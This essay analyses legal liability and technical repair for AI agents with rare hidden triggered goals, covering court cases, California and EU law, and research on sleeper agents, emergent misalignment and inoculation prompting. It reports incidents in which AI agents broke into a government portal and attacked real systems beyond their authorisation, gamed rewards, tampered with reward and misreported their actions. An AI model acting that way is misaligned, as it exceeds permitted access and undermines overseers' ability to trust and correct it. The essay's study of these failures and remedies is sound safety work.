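After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. A page linked from that answer ruled out applying after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

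Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument remarkable and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The quoted words are his summary of the argument, but *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's senators by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, quotes a news report that attributes them to the airline.

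Rivers attributed the chatbot's answer to the airline in only a few sentences, but Moffatt still had to show that the airline had been careless. Air Canada made this easy by giving no information about how its chatbot worked and not explaining why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. Rivers didn't ask how often the chatbot gave the wrong answer. A company that had tested its purchasing agent on 3 million tenders and paid people to review its awards would have a much better defence. The losing firm would also need a legal basis for its claim. Moffatt was a customer, but the firm might have to rely on the terms of the tender or on procurement law.

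California adopted a similar rule on attribution with AB 316. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts, which dates the rule from 1 January 2026, calls it "narrow but targeted". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the argument, so the bill was meant to rule it out before anyone did.

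The purchasing company's excuse, that its agent is honest and only a fragment is corrupt, looks like a version of the barred defence. The statute's definition of artificial intelligence covers a whole machine-based system, with no exception for its parts. But the final text expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, after two business groups objected that the bill might keep out any evidence about an AI system. The company could therefore still cite the agent's 9,999,990 honest recommendations a day to argue that it had no reason to expect the other ten.

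That argument gets weaker once a reviewer has seen a biased award recur, because the next one is foreseeable. Even then, the statute doesn't make the company liable, so the claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it.

### Is a product defective if it fails once in a million uses?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, without requiring the claimant to show carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the date from 9 December. Products placed on the market earlier remain under the old directive of 1985.

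Under these rules, the purchasing company couldn't recover its overpayments, and the losing firm couldn't recover its lost profit. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, and only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. Firms would have to rely on contracts or other national law.

Suppose instead that the developer sells a version of the agent that orders medicines for households. When a listing contains the phrase, the agent chooses the favoured supplier's tablets, even if the customer has told it she is allergic to them. This happens in one order in a million, and one customer becomes seriously ill.

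A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test sets no threshold for how often a product may fail. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product, how people can be expected to use it, and the needs of its intended users.

Whether the flaw seems tolerable depends on which orders one counts. The developer would count all of them, which gives a failure rate of one in a million. If human pharmacists made such a mistake once in 100,000 orders, the agent would be ten times safer, and the developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfection. The customer would count only orders from listings that contain the phrase, where the agent fails every time. She could argue that reading sellers' listings is an ordinary use of the product, and that people are entitled to expect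 it not to put a supplier's sales ahead of an allergy. The developer's argument is stronger for the agent that lapses at random, because its failure rate is one in a million whichever orders one counts.

The customer's argument seems stronger for a rare goal, because she can describe an ordinary situation in which the product is reliably dangerous. A 2015 judgment on pacemakers, made under the old directive, gives her some support. The EU's Court of Justice held that if devices from one production series had a potential defect, a patient's device could count as defective without proof that it had the fault. Copies of a model are even more alike than devices from one series, so a trigger that works on one copy should work on all of them. But patients' lives depended on those devices, and people may not be entitled to expect as much safety from a shopping assistant.

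### What the injured customer has to prove

The customer has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless or that the agent had a goal. The best evidence would be a rerun of her order on the same version of the model, but the developer has both the model and the record of the order.

If the claimant can present enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. This duty covers evidence already at the developer's disposal. It is less clear that a court could order new reruns under it. If the developer withholds evidence it should disclose, the court must presume that the agent was defective.

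Two other presumptions could help her:

- The court presumes a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances. Ordering tablets to which she is allergic may qualify. A biased choice with a plausible written reason is a harder case, because the agent appears to be working properly.
- The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely.

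The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. For example, it could run her order 100 times on the same version with the same listing and show that the agent chose safe tablets every time. That would be good evidence against a trigger in the listing, but not against a random lapse. Running the order with a cleaned-up listing that lacked the phrase would prove nothing. The test therefore needs the exact input, and a developer that deletes its records after a month may leave the customer with no way to show what happened.

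She also has to claim in time, because the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the manufacturer placed the product on the market. The law allows longer for injuries that take time to appear, but not when the trigger itself is slow to occur.

### Could anyone have found the trigger?

Even if the agent was defective, the developer can avoid liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. It seems to fit a rarely triggered goal well, since no audit can try every trigger.

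How much the defence covers depends on what counts as discoverable. If a flaw is discoverable whenever one run with the right phrase would have revealed it, almost every software flaw qualifies and the defence is nearly useless. If the developer only has to show that its own tests missed the trigger, it benefits from testing badly. The word "objective" counts against the second reading, because it refers to what science could find, not what this developer looked for.

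A more workable question is whether a competent search using the best methods of the time would probably have found the trigger. Audit results from test models would then become evidence in court. For instance, Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits missed a planted loyalty, but a sample of the training data sometimes revealed the attack. A developer that had never looked at its training data would struggle to prove that nobody could have found a similar flaw. One that had used every available method would have a good case, particularly if the harmful behaviour came from examples that each looked harmless.

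The defence that a flaw was undiscoverable also becomes harder to use over time. It depends on the state of knowledge when the product came onto the market or while it remained within the manufacturer's control, and a developer that can send out updates keeps control. Once investigators have traced one customer's illness to the phrase, the developer can hardly call the flaw undiscoverable when the next customer falls ill. The developer also cannot avoid liability by saying that the flaw arose after release if the cause was its own software update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

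Harm from the same rare goal might lead to compensation in one EU member state and none in another, because member states can keep existing rules that make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. They can also introduce new rules of this kind for specific categories of products if they can justify them in the public interest.

The California and EU rules compare as follows:

| What the defendant argues | California | EU directive |
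|---|---|---|
| The AI, or a fragment of it, acted on its own | Barred as a defence | Not one of the listed exemptions |
| Nobody could have expected the trigger | Evidence on foreseeability is allowed | A defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, unless national law removes it |
| An outsider put the phrase into the listing | Evidence of the outsider's fault is allowed | Does not reduce what the developer owes the injured person |

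The last row matters if someone like the salesman learns the phrase. Under the EU rules, the injured customer can recover the full amount from the developer even though the salesman contributed to the harm. In California, the developer can try to shift some of the blame to him.

### What did the company know?

Arguments about foreseeability depend on what a company knew, and knowledge of a rare goal may be spread among several people. Suppose one reviewer at the purchasing company knows that a certain tender produces a biased award every time. A filing clerk has noticed an odd phrase in that tender and a few others. An engineer knows that the model sometimes reacts strongly to single phrases. Together they could work out what is wrong, but they have never told each other what they know.

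An American appeals court considered this kind of problem in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than that by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, and the appeals court upheld the convictions, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their employees and shouldn't escape liability just because no single employee had all of it.

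Lawyers call this the collective knowledge doctrine. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that later readers had read too much into the case, which they thought was really about a bank that had avoided learning the truth. In 2010, another federal appeals court rejected the approach in a fraud case against a government contractor, objecting that a jury could add up innocent facts and find a company guilty of knowing something that nobody in it knew.

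Under the bank's approach, the purchasing company knew about the trigger once its three employees had the relevant facts between them. Under the critics' approach, a court would have to find someone who understood the problem or deliberately avoided understanding it. The critics' point is strong where the law punishes a guilty mind, because combining facts known to different employees doesn't create an intention. It is weaker where the question is only whether a careful company would have put the facts together.

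Neither approach supports treating the contents of the model's weights as the company's knowledge. Otherwise, the company would be deemed to know about every trigger from the day it installed the agent, and evidence on foreseeability would be pointless.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

A recent event in Australia shows how much can depend on when a developer learns what its agent did. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI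 later wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, the responsible agency, at an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

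On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began his testimony to a parliamentary committee in Sydney with an apology. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". Kwon said this should not have happened, though a company could have used the lack of direction as an excuse. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that he also promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future and monitor the training of new models more closely.

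In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon says OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it. By then, the company was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, and had informed more than 100 organisations. Evidently, a company can hold the record of an agent's misconduct for weeks before anyone there reads it.

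Kwon's answer shows that a person can be held accountable for what an agent did without anyone knowing whether a persona or the whole model had broken in. He could explain what had happened, accept criticism and promise changes, which the agent couldn't have done. But an apology to a parliamentary committee isn't a finding of liability, and the Australian government was still considering whether the access had broken Australian law. The agent also seems to have pursued its assigned task by means that nobody had authorised, and there is no evidence that it had a hidden, rarely triggered goal.

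### What regulators ask of an assessor

Liability rules mostly apply after someone has suffered harm, while regulators can require an assessor to look for a rare goal beforehand. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so an assessor can't dismiss a goal just because its trigger is rare. An assessor may also give special weight to a very unlikely catastrophe, because the definition doesn't require multiplying probability by severity.

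The Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet these duties. Its list of sources of systemic risk includes a model's propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as misalignment with human intentions. The code attributes these propensities to the model and has no separate category for personas or sub-agents.

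A tendency that appears only with the phrase is still a tendency of the model, so an assessor who suspects a rare goal has to report more than the assistant's honesty in ordinary use. The assessor has to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Signatories to the code also commit to monitoring after release and to testing methods that reduce the chance that a test fails to bring out a behaviour or that the model hides it. If the assessor has a specific suspicion, such as favouritism towards one supplier, clean results from general tests would be weak evidence against it.

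The code is less useful for estimating the probability itself, which rises if someone like the salesman learns the trigger phrase. A sensible assessor would report both the rate under present conditions and the rate if an outsider deliberately used the phrase.

These duties would probably not cover the purchasing agent's bias. The code singles out four systemic risks: misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A $5,000 overpayment is none of these. The developer would have to take the bias more seriously if the same trigger also made the model help the supplier it favours break into a rival's computers.

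### Giving the agents a company of their own

Existing law can usually hold a person or company responsible for what an AI does, but some legal scholars think this won't be enough. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two problems of identity. "Thin" identity links an AI's actions to a human who can answer for them. "Thick" identity divides AIs into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can give the AIs themselves a reason to behave.

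They argue that thin identity leaves many harms undeterred because people can't watch everything their agents do. If the law punished only Walmart when an employee committed a murder, it would give the employee, who is best placed to prevent the murder, no incentive to do so. Punishment also has to reach the right agent. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty.

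The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal person that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key and could give other AIs limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. Any action carrying the A-corp's digital signature would count as the A-corp's own, and the A-corp couldn't defend itself by saying that a sub-agent had acted alone.

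Arbel and colleagues expect that nobody will need to work out beforehand which AIs share a goal. AIs need money and computing power to achieve almost anything, so a manager would give broad permissions only to AIs it trusted to use them for the manager's goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and disappear. The survivors would tend to act like single agents with coherent goals, and would try to avoid paying damages.

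Suppose an A-corp runs the purchasing agent as a service. The A-corp earns one cent per task, or $100,000 a day, and owes its customer $5,000 for each biased award. This arrangement solves the thin problem well, because each award carries the A-corp's signature and the customer knows whom to sue, whether or not a persona made the decision.

The thick part works less well. If the customer discovers every biased award, the A-corp pays $50,000 a day, half of its income, and has a strong incentive to find the trigger. But if reviewers catch only one biased award in a thousand, as in an earlier example, it pays about $50 a day on average and can ignore the problem. A court could restore the incentive by ordering the A-corp to pay $5 million for each biased award discovered. However, Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability by default, so if the A-corp had only $1 million, the other $4 million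 would go unpaid unless a court made the owners pay. They accept that lawmakers might have to extend the owners' liability.

The manager may also trust the wrong AIs. In one of their examples, a copy of Claude examines its own goals, infers that exact copies share them and confidently creates more. A purchasing agent that examined its goals when the trigger phrase was absent might find only a wish to choose the best offer, and would then give full permissions to copies that all had the same trigger. The threat of damages might lead the honest assistant to buy better checks, but it might have no effect on a fragment that is active in ten tasks a day and makes no plans. Limited permissions would still help, because if no copy could award a contract above $100,000 by itself, the phrase could not make a single copy award a $5 million one.

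Argentina's government has proposed something similar. Its bill on "Automated Companies", sent to Congress on 29 May 2026, would make such a company answer with its assets for harm that its AI agents cause. The three A-corp scholars object in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* that the bill lacks the registries and digital keys that victims would need to find the right company. The losing bidder already knows who ran the tender, but it would have difficulty proving that the award was biased, and a registry wouldn't help with that.

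Daniel Gervais and John Nay recommend keeping questions of legal status, attribution and governance separate. In the purchasing example, the status question is whether the agent can own money or be sued. The attribution question is whose act a biased award is, and the governance question is who must check the agent and how. The A-corp answers all three together by giving legal status to a collection of AIs. But Rivers attributed a chatbot's words to an airline without giving the chatbot any legal status, and California's legislature did much the same for AI in general. A court could also treat the biased award as the purchasing company's act. It would still have to decide what checks the company should have had in place, and giving the agent legal status wouldn't answer that.

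## Should the repair target the trigger or the whole model?

Somebody has to prevent the next biased award, regardless of who pays for past ones. Suppose a reviewer at the purchasing company has found a tender that produces a biased award on every rerun, and an engineer has traced the bias to the phrase. The company and the developer can choose from five main repairs, each of which assumes something different about where the goal is located.

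| Repair | What it assumes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Block the phrase in incoming tenders | Only this phrase brings the goal out | Another wording does the same |
| Train the agent to score tenders with the phrase fairly | The goal is tied to the contexts where people saw it | The goal stays behind a cue that the new training never covered |
| Change the training that produced the bias, and train again from an earlier version | The goal came from data or rewards that somebody can identify | Nobody finds the source, or there are several |
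| Restrict and monitor the deployed system | The goal may be anywhere, but the harm has to pass a point the company controls | The harm looks like ordinary work |
| Withdraw the model | The fault is in these weights, and nobody can separate it from the rest | The replacement learned the same thing from the same data |

The company can combine these, and it should filter out the phrase on the first day, since that takes an engineer a few hours and saves $50,000 a day. Whether the filter is enough depends on how often a repair aimed at the known context leaves the goal in place.

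### What safety training leaves behind

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave maliciously when a trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour with safety training. According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning (which uses examples of good answers), reinforcement learning, and adversarial training (which uses inputs chosen to provoke misconduct).

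This could happen to the purchasing agent. If no training input contains the phrase, training has nothing to correct. Adversarial training has a better chance, but it can only penalise the failures it finds. It might make the problem worse by teaching the agent to respond only to the exact phrase, much as near misses made Lamerton and Roger's loyal models selective.

Hubinger's team planted its triggers, but *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) reports a similar result in models where nobody had planted one. The models learned to cheat for reward in a realistic training process and became misaligned in other ways too. The researchers then gave them standard safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70%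 of it remained on some tests of agentic tasks.

A developer that repaired the purchasing agent this way could still have most of the problem, even if the agent discussed fair tendering honestly and at length, because its job is agentic work rather than conversation.

Dubiński and colleagues ran a smaller version of the same repair. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code until it was broadly misaligned, then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Afterwards it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the instructions asked for answers as Python text, 0.41% were misaligned, which is about ten times the rate for standard questions but only about ten answers in 2,400. In earlier experiments, GPT-4o trained on insecure code had given misaligned answers 65% of the time when prompts resembled coding tasks. Those prompts may have been different, but training on helpful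 conversations seems to have removed nearly all of the triggered behaviour as well.

Whether the remaining probability matters depends on who controls the trigger. If a repair lowered the purchasing agent's elicitation probability from 100% to 0.4%, the phrase would cause about 15 biased awards a year instead of 3,650. But if the salesman got the phrase into 1% of tenders, the repaired agent would still make 146,000 biased awards a year.

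A triggered behaviour may survive a repair and still be hard to remove without damaging the rest of the model. Dubiński and colleagues cite two relevant findings. Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that triggers that make a model switch languages work largely through the same components the model normally uses for the output language, so cutting those out would presumably damage ordinary work. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct representations inside a model, which could explain how training suppresses one and leaves the other.

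### A remedy that can create a trigger

MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model in its training prompts that the bad behaviour is acceptable, for example that it may cheat on this task. Cheating during training is then less likely to teach the model that it is an assistant that cheats against its developer's wishes. The method reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic began using it to train Claude.

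Dubiński and colleagues found that the added statement can itself become a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, all 90 in a distinctive format. When asked for its name in that format, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. They then trained other copies with the added statement "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten copies almost never claimed to be Hitler without the statement, but did so nearly every time with it. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often triggered the persona.

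The size of the effect is hard to predict, because a different added instruction gave much narrower triggers. The effect also shrank when the experiments came closer to Anthropic's method. GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions, either from another model's answers or from its own. With the inoculating instruction present, it later gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's answers and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on another model's reasoning as well as its answers cut the rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in a comparison without reasoning.

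These experiments were small and didn't use reinforcement learning, so they don't refute Anthropic's result. But the evidence from reinforcement learning isn't entirely consistent. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute followed up Anthropic's work, and a reader of their post pointed out that the instruction inviting the model to cheat had the highest average rate of misalignment, but also that most of the rates were low and the error bars were wide.

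### Ten failures that automated researchers reduced

Some alignment failures do respond well to targeted training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten of them, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, apply it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, see the score and try again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

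closed fraction = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks together, and a separate evaluator rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and on almost all the conversational audits. This is good evidence that a repair can generalise beyond the examples used to make it. The breadth of the target seems to matter, because agents that optimised against a single benchmark did not find a repair that generalised. A developer that trains the purchasing agent only on the one tender where a reviewer noticed the bias runs a similar risk.

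The tests would probably not reveal a rare trigger, though. If the company used 1,000 ordinary tenders as a benchmark, the purchasing agent would almost certainly score all of them fairly, so its score would already be perfect before any repair. The closed fraction would then be zero divided by zero, and no method could get credit for removing the goal. The unseen benchmark and the audits would also miss the goal unless they happened to include the phrase. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no benchmark for an unknown or rare failure, which would leave the agents with nothing to optimise against.

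Once the company knows the phrase, it can build a benchmark from 1,000 tenders that contain it. The agent would fail nearly all the tenders where another firm deserved to win, so the automated researchers would have plenty to improve. At about $4 an hour each, five of them working for 48 hours would cost $960 plus computing time. The company should keep back some tenders with reworded phrases, and some tasks where the agent could help the supplier in other ways. Good scores on those would show that the repair had also weakened the goal in related contexts, but would be weak evidence about whether a second, unrelated phrase could still trigger it.

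### Repairing the training

Changing the training that produced a behaviour can remove it from many contexts at once, including ones nobody has tested. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic returned to a version saved before the model had learned these behaviours, and changed the tasks.

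Going back three days took little effort because the habit showed up in ordinary training soon after it arose. The purchasing agent might have acquired its bias months before anyone noticed, in which case going back three days would not remove it.

Anthropic has experimental evidence that flawed training tasks can cause serious misconduct elsewhere. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real tasks that models could cheat on, or had cheated on. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did. The same version also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Blocking only the route to Hugging Face would not have fixed the flawed training.

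Developers can't always find the cause of a rare behavior. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning behind Mythos 5's attack on PyPI and found no single root cause. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, the model acted recklessly or dishonestly and excused its actions as simulated, mostly in computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. This became less common as training went on, so the training wasn't obviously rewarding it.

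Anthropic could still reduce the problem. It continued training from a version of Mythos 5 saved partway through training, with more tasks designed to teach good conduct, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The finished Mythos 5, trained from the same point without the extra tasks, scored 4.1. This kind of repair treats the fault as a general tendency and doesn't require knowing every situation that triggers it.

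The repair doesn't remove the fault completely. In the exercise where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Both newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

### Limits around the model

The fourth repair leaves the goal in the model and tries to stop the harm. Anthropic checked whether a safeguard from its coding product, which reviews an agent's actions before they take effect, would have blocked the models in three of the real incidents. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that attack looked like a normal exercise. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried other routes, though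 only simple ones.

After learning of the incidents, Anthropic built monitors that reliably catch a model probing its sandbox (the closed environment it works in) or unexpectedly reaching the internet. A biased score in a tender involves neither, so the purchasing company would need limits suited to its own risk, such as human approval for every very large contract or a scoring step that receives only prices and specifications.

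### A pause and a shelved release

At the end of August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks after its models attacked real systems. Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune that Anthropic was the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI, which had stopped some training for two weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused the tasks to gain time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes. Most of the training then resumed, but some high-risk tasks stayed paused until people could review them.

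This pause addressed the models' surroundings, whereas an earlier measure had dealt with what they were learning. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month, and in that time it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults such as rewarding cheating. Neither measure involved withdrawing a released model.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. It sometimes used outside tools without asking. These faults appeared in internal tests, and the press reports mention no narrow trigger that OpenAI could have blocked.

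Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI shelved one trained version but would use the same base model for later versions, look for the root cause, and apply reinforcement learning that rewards the right conduct. In effect, the company treated the fault as belonging to the finished version and correctable by further training. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the decision, as Anthropic may have had for its pause.

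OpenAI also changed the environment its models ran in, so the contrast is more between the measures than between the companies. In August, OpenAI kept many training and testing jobs paused until it could move them to stricter security. After a later escape it stopped more work, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access. The same article reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. Withdrawing a version can therefore be less disruptive than it sounds, though a new release doesn't by itself show that the old fault is gone.

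### The cost of blaming too much or too little

If the company discards the purchasing agent because of one phrase, and that phrase was the whole problem, it unnecessarily replaces a useful system whose fault it understands with one whose faults it doesn't. A replacement may behave better on average but worse in a particular situation. When Anthropic reran decision points from three of the incidents with other models, Opus 5 usually backed off more often than the model originally involved, but in one of the three incidents it backed off less often.

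Retraining the whole model to be more cautious can also make it less useful. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at avoiding "model laziness", the habit of stopping before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

Blaming too little can do more harm than blaming too much, as with Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained two versions of it, one with early forms of the tasks that reward a model for accepting failure and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks omitting the tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the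 model's unusual misalignment. It had reasonable grounds at the time, because the tests showed only a small difference and the tasks seemed to make the model lazy. But the tests had never covered the conditions in which Mythos 5 behaved worst.

Reviewers can make a similar mistake with a single warning. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed automated flags as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training longer.

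A rough calculation can compare the two kinds of mistake. Let q be the chance that a local repair leaves the goal active, and r the chance that a replacement model has a comparable fault. Let H be the harm that such a fault would do before anyone noticed, and C the extra cost of replacing the model. Replacement is then worth it if

(q − r) × H > C

Suppose the agent saves the company $200,000 a day and replacing it takes 30 days, so C is $6 million. With the weak reviewing described earlier, the bias takes 100 days on average to notice and costs $5 million by then. That is less than C, so replacement isn't worth it even if the local repair is certain to fail. But if a failed repair could also bias the ten huge contracts a day, at $5 million each, and this went unnoticed for ten days, H would be $500 million. Replacement would then be worth it if q exceeded r by more than 1.2 percentage points.

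No test described here can measure q that precisely. When the stakes are high, reducing H by withholding a permission is usually easier than proving that q is small.

### A rule for choosing the repair

When a harmful behaviour recurs on a rerun, the company should block the known trigger at once. It should also require a person's approval for any single action whose harm nobody could reverse, since the calculation above assumes that somebody will notice the harm in time to limit it. It can then keep the model with a local repair if four conditions hold:

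1. The behaviour is gone from contexts that the repair didn't use. These should include rewordings of the trigger, long agentic tasks, and prompts that resemble the training data suspected of causing it.
2. The developer has found what in the training produced the behaviour, and has checked what else the same source might have taught the model.
3. The remaining harm would be tolerable even if an outsider put the trigger into every input they could reach.
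4. On a cautious estimate of q, (q − r) × H is less than C.

If only the second condition fails, the company can keep using the model but should not give it new permissions, because nobody knows what else came from the same source. If any other condition fails and tighter limits on the deployed system can't fix the problem, the company should withdraw this version. The developer should then return to a version saved before the behaviour arose or train a new one with changed tasks. If the behaviour returns in the new version, the developer should look for the fault in the base model or the data the versions share.
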